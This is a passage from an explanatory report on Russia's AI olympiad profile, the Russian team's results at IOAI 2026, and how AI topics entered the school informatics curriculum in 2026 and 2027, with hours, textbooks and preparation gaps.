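This arrangement differs from the usual one in school subjects, where Russia selects its international teams through the national olympiad. The law also grants exam-free admission to members of teams formed under the Ministry of Education's procedure. HSE's list of international olympiads recognised for this purpose includes the International Olympiad in Informatics but not the IOAI, so an IOAI medal does not seem to give its holder an automatic right to a place there. However, medallists usually have other awards or high exam scores, and HSE University (2025) reported that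 two gold medallists and a silver medallist from the 2025 team had enrolled.

### The IOAI in August 2026

All eight members of the Russian team won medals in Astana, Kazakhstan, seven gold and one bronze. A tenth-grader from St Petersburg had the best result of all the contestants. Russia came first in the country ranking, ahead of China and Poland, and Polish Radio confirms that order. The Russian organisers derive the title "champion" from the medal table, but the country ranking is unofficial, as the Kazakh outlet DKNews (2026) points out in *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall*.

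The AI Alliance reports that 465 students from 105 countries took part in the contest. *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Turkish research agency TÜBİTAK, gives 473 students from 108 countries. Before the event, the IOAI's organisers had registered more than 120 teams from 103 countries and territories, so some sent more than one team. Late registrations and absences could easily explain the differences.

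Contestants had two six-hour rounds with three problems each. The first round involved audio, controlling robots in a virtual environment and searching for words by meaning. In the second, students had to write a program that recognises text produced by large language models, generate versions of the olympiad's logo and carry out an adversarial attack on an image-recognition model. One of the Russian gold medallists told Vesti that he found the second round harder (*Российские школьники поделились впечатлениями от победы на олимпиаде по ИИ*, 2026).

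An adversarial attack changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the model produce a wrong output. Suppose a very simple model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. A photograph of a dog scores −5. The attacker raises the brightness by 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 wherever the weight is negative. Each change adds only 0.001 to the total, but together they add 10, so the score becomes 5 and the model outputs "cat". Real networks are more complicated, but attackers use the same idea of making many tiny changes that all push the result the way they want.

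These problems are much more like those in the final of the All-Russian AI Olympiad, which also has two six-hour rounds, than the sequences and inequalities in the AI profile's first regional round. Someone who prepared only for the profile's early stages would have practised few of the skills needed.

### Does the AI profile deserve any credit?

Russia's team also took first place at the IOAI in 2024 and 2025, before the profile existed. In 2025 its students won six gold medals, one silver and one bronze in the individual contest, a few weeks before the first school stage in the new profile. The 2026 result is better by one medal, a gold instead of a silver. A change that small could easily come from a different group of students or a different set of problems.

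The competition had 64 per cent more contestants than in 2025, so keeping first place was an achievement. But Central University and the AI Alliance had also prepared the earlier teams, and their training is a more obvious explanation for the win than a school contest in its first year.

The profile could still have helped by drawing a talented student into the field who then applied for the IOAI selection, or by teaching a future medallist something useful as they prepared for its rounds. The eight medallists studied in St Petersburg, Novosibirsk, Moscow, Volgograd, Izhevsk and at the Sirius centre near Sochi. Six were in eleventh grade and two in tenth, so all of them could have entered the profile, but these details do not show whether they did.

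A list of the profile's finalists and award-holders by name would show which of the eight medallists were among them. Even if all eight were, the profile may not have contributed to their medals, since students who can win gold at the IOAI are also likely to do well in a national contest on the same subject. The date of each medallist's first AI contest would matter more. If it was the profile's school stage in autumn 2025, that would be good evidence that the profile had brought a new student into the field, whereas a medallist who won the All-Russian AI Olympiad in 2024 had already discovered machine learning without it.

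## From the olympiad to the school course in September 2026

On 20 May 2026, Education Minister Sergey Kravtsov announced that an artificial intelligence profile would join the advanced informatics course in Russian schools from 1 September. He said it had grown out of the olympiad profile. Students would learn how neural networks work and how to find errors in the networks' answers, www1.ru reported. The school profile has the same name as the olympiad contest but is a set of topics within an existing subject.

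Reports differed on who would study the profile. According to Dmitry Kalak's *Russia to Introduce Artificial Intelligence Studies in School Curriculum*, which relays the business outlet RBC, it was for students who take advanced informatics and compete in olympiads. RIA Dagestan's *Школьники с 1 сентября начнут изучать профиль «Искусственный интеллект»* (2026) mentions only the advanced lessons. The second version is more plausible, since a teacher can hardly teach part of an ordinary course only to the olympiad contestants.

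### What the lessons cover

*От нейросетей до собственных систем* (Life.ru, 2026) reports further details that the Ministry's press service gave in August. In 2026/27, informatics students learn the basics and applications of artificial intelligence and machine learning. Those at the advanced level also study data analysis and the principles, capabilities and limits of AI. The course adds building and training neural networks on 1 September 2027, when a new standard for grades 10 and 11 takes effect.

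Much of the 2026/27 content was already in the course. In *Обновление учебного предмета «Информатика»* (2026), Samylkina, Kostenko and Volynchuk write that advanced informatics introduced students to data analysis, machine learning and AI, but that these topics needed expanding. Maksim Kostenko heads the Lednev Institute, which develops school curricula for the Ministry. They submitted the article in January, almost four months before the Minister's announcement. The change in September 2026 was therefore probably modest, and the larger one is due in 2027.

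The institute's guidance for teachers of grades 7 to 9, *Методические рекомендации по изучению основ искусственного интеллекта* by Samylkina and Salakhova (2025), shows what such lessons can look like. In one exercise, students use an AI search service to write a short note on Soviet computers and must cite their sources. Samylkina and Salakhova warn that these services can cite sources wrongly, so a person has to check them. In another exercise, students point a phone camera at their textbook and see how the angle and light affect what an image search finds.

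A third exercise tests a voice assistant with an ambiguous sentence. In it, a daughter has persuaded her mother to buy a computer when "she" grows up, and the assistant has to say who will grow up. Russian grammar suggests the mother, but common sense suggests the daughter. Language models have handled such questions well for several years, so a class may not find any error to discuss. Checking sources is a more useful exercise, because students will need to do it however good the models become.

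### Hours and the choice of level

| Grades | Basic course, hours a week | Advanced course, hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 1 | 2 |
| 10–11 | 1 | 4 |

Schools do not have to offer the advanced course. Informatics is compulsory in grades 7 to 9, but the second weekly hour comes from the part of the timetable that schools and families decide. In grades 10 and 11, the advanced course is mainly for students who plan to study computing at university. Samylkina, Kostenko and Volynchuk recommend that schools prefer the advanced level.

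The draft programme of the Engineering Lyceum in Novosibirsk, Pavel Mul's *Рабочая программа по информатике для 10 и 11 классов, углубленный уровень* (2025), sets out 272 hours of informatics over two years, which shows how much time a committed school can provide. Even at this lyceum, few students chose the artificial intelligence profile at the olympiad's school stage in autumn 2025.

Students in the basic course get much less. Samylkina and Salakhova write that the one hour a week in grades 7 to 9 is already too full for separate AI topics. Teachers can only bring in examples, and a student who wants more has to do a project or join an activity outside lessons. The basic course for grades 10 and 11 is just as crowded. Its revisers removed the Hamming code, a method of correcting errors in transmitted data, because there was no time to practise it.

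### Textbooks and teachers

The AI Alliance (2026) announced in February that the Ministry had added the "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence" textbooks to the federal list by order No. 973. The Alliance's member companies wrote them with the Prosveshchenie publishing house. The three books, for grades 5–6, 7–8 and 9, come with videos, quizzes, guidelines for teachers and a website where students can practise with Russian generative models.

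The series stops at grade 9, just before the four-hour advanced course begins. There is an older study aid for grades 10 and 11, which Kalinin, Samylkina and Salakhova published with Prosveshchenie in 2023.

The companies also have a commercial interest in the books. Alexander Vedyakhin of Sber, who chairs the Alliance's supervisory board, said keen students could go on to build their own projects on GigaChat, Sber's model. Daria Kozlova of Yandex said students who practise regularly with the company's AI tools score over 10 points above average in the Unified State Exam. Students who practise regularly may be stronger to begin with, so the comparison does not show that the tools raise scores.

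It is unclear how many schools started teaching the profile. Kommersant's *Курс по ИИ станет обязательным для школьников 5–11-х классов* (2026) confirms that it became part of the advanced course on 1 September, but gives no number of schools or classes. A count could also be misleading, because the course already covered some AI and a school could report that it had introduced the profile without changing its lessons.

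Skolkovo, a state-backed innovation centre near Moscow, has a separate project whose scale is clearer than that of the Ministry's profile. It planned to make AI lessons compulsory at two pilot schools from September, as part of a programme for grades 1 to 11 (Skolkovo, 2026).

The Ministry has prepared written guidance for teachers, but this may not be enough for someone who has never trained a model. There is also little evidence on how an average class would cope with the harder material planned for 2027. Samylkina, Kostenko and Volynchuk report that they monitored whether students could manage it, but their students came from Moscow schools in the city's specialised IT programmes and attended classes at a teacher-training university. Even if these students succeeded, that would be weak evidence of how students would do at a rural school where the informatics teacher also teaches mathematics.

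According to the same paper, teachers discussed the draft standard and approved its principle that schools should have a good reason to use AI tools and should follow ethical and legal rules when using them. Their approval doesn't show that they feel confident teaching machine learning. Kravtsov said in August that the Ministry did not plan to replace traditional teaching with neural networks.

### The other AI course

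In August, Kravtsov also ruled out a separate compulsory subject in AI. Two weeks later, the Ministry announced a course called "Artificial Intelligence and Information Security". It was to start in every school in the second quarter of 2026/27, according to RIA Novosti's *В российских школах хотят ввести курс по ИИ и информбезопасности* (2026).

By 9 October the plan had changed. Kravtsov told a forum in Innopolis that schools would only try out the course from the second quarter, and that it would become compulsory for grades 5 to 11 the following September. The two promises are easier to reconcile if the course stays outside the main timetable, and Irina Petrova's *Школьники будут изучать искусственный интеллект в курсе информатики* (2026), published on 20 November, describes it as extracurricular. A compulsory extracurricular course may still feel much like another subject to students.

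This course would reach far more students than the profile, but it probably has less to do with the olympiad. Its title suggests that it teaches safe everyday use of AI. The new standard for grades 10 and 11 has a similar aim for students outside the advanced course. In *Все старшеклассники с 2027 года будут осваивать искусственный интеллект* (2026), Kostenko told RIA Novosti that every school must create conditions for its graduates to understand the basic principles of AI and use it in their studies and in life. That is a reasonable goal for a whole year group, but it is very different from an olympiad task such as predicting the rents of 5,776 flats.

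### Could a student prepare from the lessons alone?

A student who relied only on informatics lessons in 2026/27 would be poorly prepared for the olympiad's regional stage. The table compares the skills that the first season's papers required with the content of the advanced course before and after the change of standard.

| Skill | Where the olympiad required it | Advanced course, 2026/27 | New standard for grades 10–11, from September 2027 |
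|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Early stages and most of the first regional round | A little, such as logic and graphs | A little |
| Programming | All stages in the upper grades | Yes | Yes, with more data structures and libraries |
| Cleaning data | Second regional round | Data analysis in general | Yes |
| Training a model | Second regional round | Principles | Yes, with ready-made libraries |

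The school stage is the most accessible part because tasks such as the one on pink lemurs explain their terms. Lessons on the limits of AI would be useful background for it. The first regional round is harder to prepare for in informatics lessons because it was mostly mathematics, so a mathematics club would help more.

The new standard should make the second regional round much more accessible. Advanced students will learn to collect and clean data, choose a model, and interpret the results. They will also learn to apply image filters with a convolution matrix, an operation that was confused with matrix multiplication in Sverdlovsk's municipal paper. Samylkina, Kostenko and Volynchuk say this material will help students prepare for the AI profile, but they still recommend using extracurricular time for olympiad preparation.

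The guidance for grades 7 to 9 includes an outline for such a preparation course. Students spend grade 7 on Python, including lists, dictionaries, text files and functions. In grades 8 and 9 they move on to libraries such as pandas and scikit-learn. They classify records, group them into clusters and predict numbers, which closely matches tasks in the second regional round of 2026. They also look for association rules, which show what often occurs together, such as products that customers buy in one order. Students need only choose and use the learning algorithms in the libraries, not write their own. The outline is a good guide to that round, but it contains almost none of the mathematics needed to do well in the first round.

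Some of its worked examples contain mistakes. The first program turns whole numbers into Russian words, but it adds "zero" to every number that ends in zero, so 20 becomes "twenty zero". In another example, which merges two increasing sequences into one, the written steps output the larger of two numbers first, while the program below them correctly outputs the smaller. An experienced programmer would notice both errors quickly, but a teacher new to the subject might not. A student who submitted the first program to an automatic checker would lose points.

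A student who started the advanced course on 1 September 2026 also had only about six weeks before the school stage in Moscow Region, or roughly 24 lessons in grade 10 or 11 and 12 in grade 9. Most of those lessons would have covered other parts of informatics.

Rospotrebnadzor, the public health regulator, has capped computer use at 25 minutes a lesson, according to Kommersant. Four lessons a week would allow 100 minutes of computer practice, while the school-stage contest for grades 9 to 11 in Moscow Region lasts 235 minutes. Students need to practise at home or in a club just to get used to working for that long.

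### The second season

The 2026/27 season effectively began on 19 and 20 May 2026 with the first invitational round to include artificial intelligence. The oldest group was for grades 8 to 10, whose students would still be at school in the autumn. The second cohort could therefore try the contest before choosing a profile, and also had a full set of papers from the first season's lower stages.

Dates for the school stage vary from place to place. Moscow Region's requirements for the 2026/27 school stage set aside 12–14 October for artificial intelligence and robotics and 15–17 October for programming and information security.

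| Grades | Time for each informatics profile |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | 90 minutes |
| 7–8 | 180 minutes |
| 9–11 | 235 minutes |

The oldest group had as much time as students in Vologda had at the municipal stage a year earlier. Students in grades 9 to 11 get the same tasks, but the organisers rank each grade separately.

The timetable allows a student to enter both the artificial intelligence and programming profiles, unless Moscow Region now applies the limit of one profile per student.

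The software list is the same for all four profiles and seems to have been carried over from the old programming contest. It includes Microsoft Visual C++ 2008 and Python 3.2, which dates from 2011, but no data libraries. Some of the worked examples in the Lednev Institute's guidance would not run on that version of Python because they use text-formatting syntax added in 2016. The list allows other tools named in the contestants' instructions, and the contest website may run a newer version, so the list may have had little effect during the contest. But a school that installed only the listed software would have left its students without the tools they need for the second regional round.

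The 2027 final will also be the first in artificial intelligence with guaranteed places for the previous year's award-holders.
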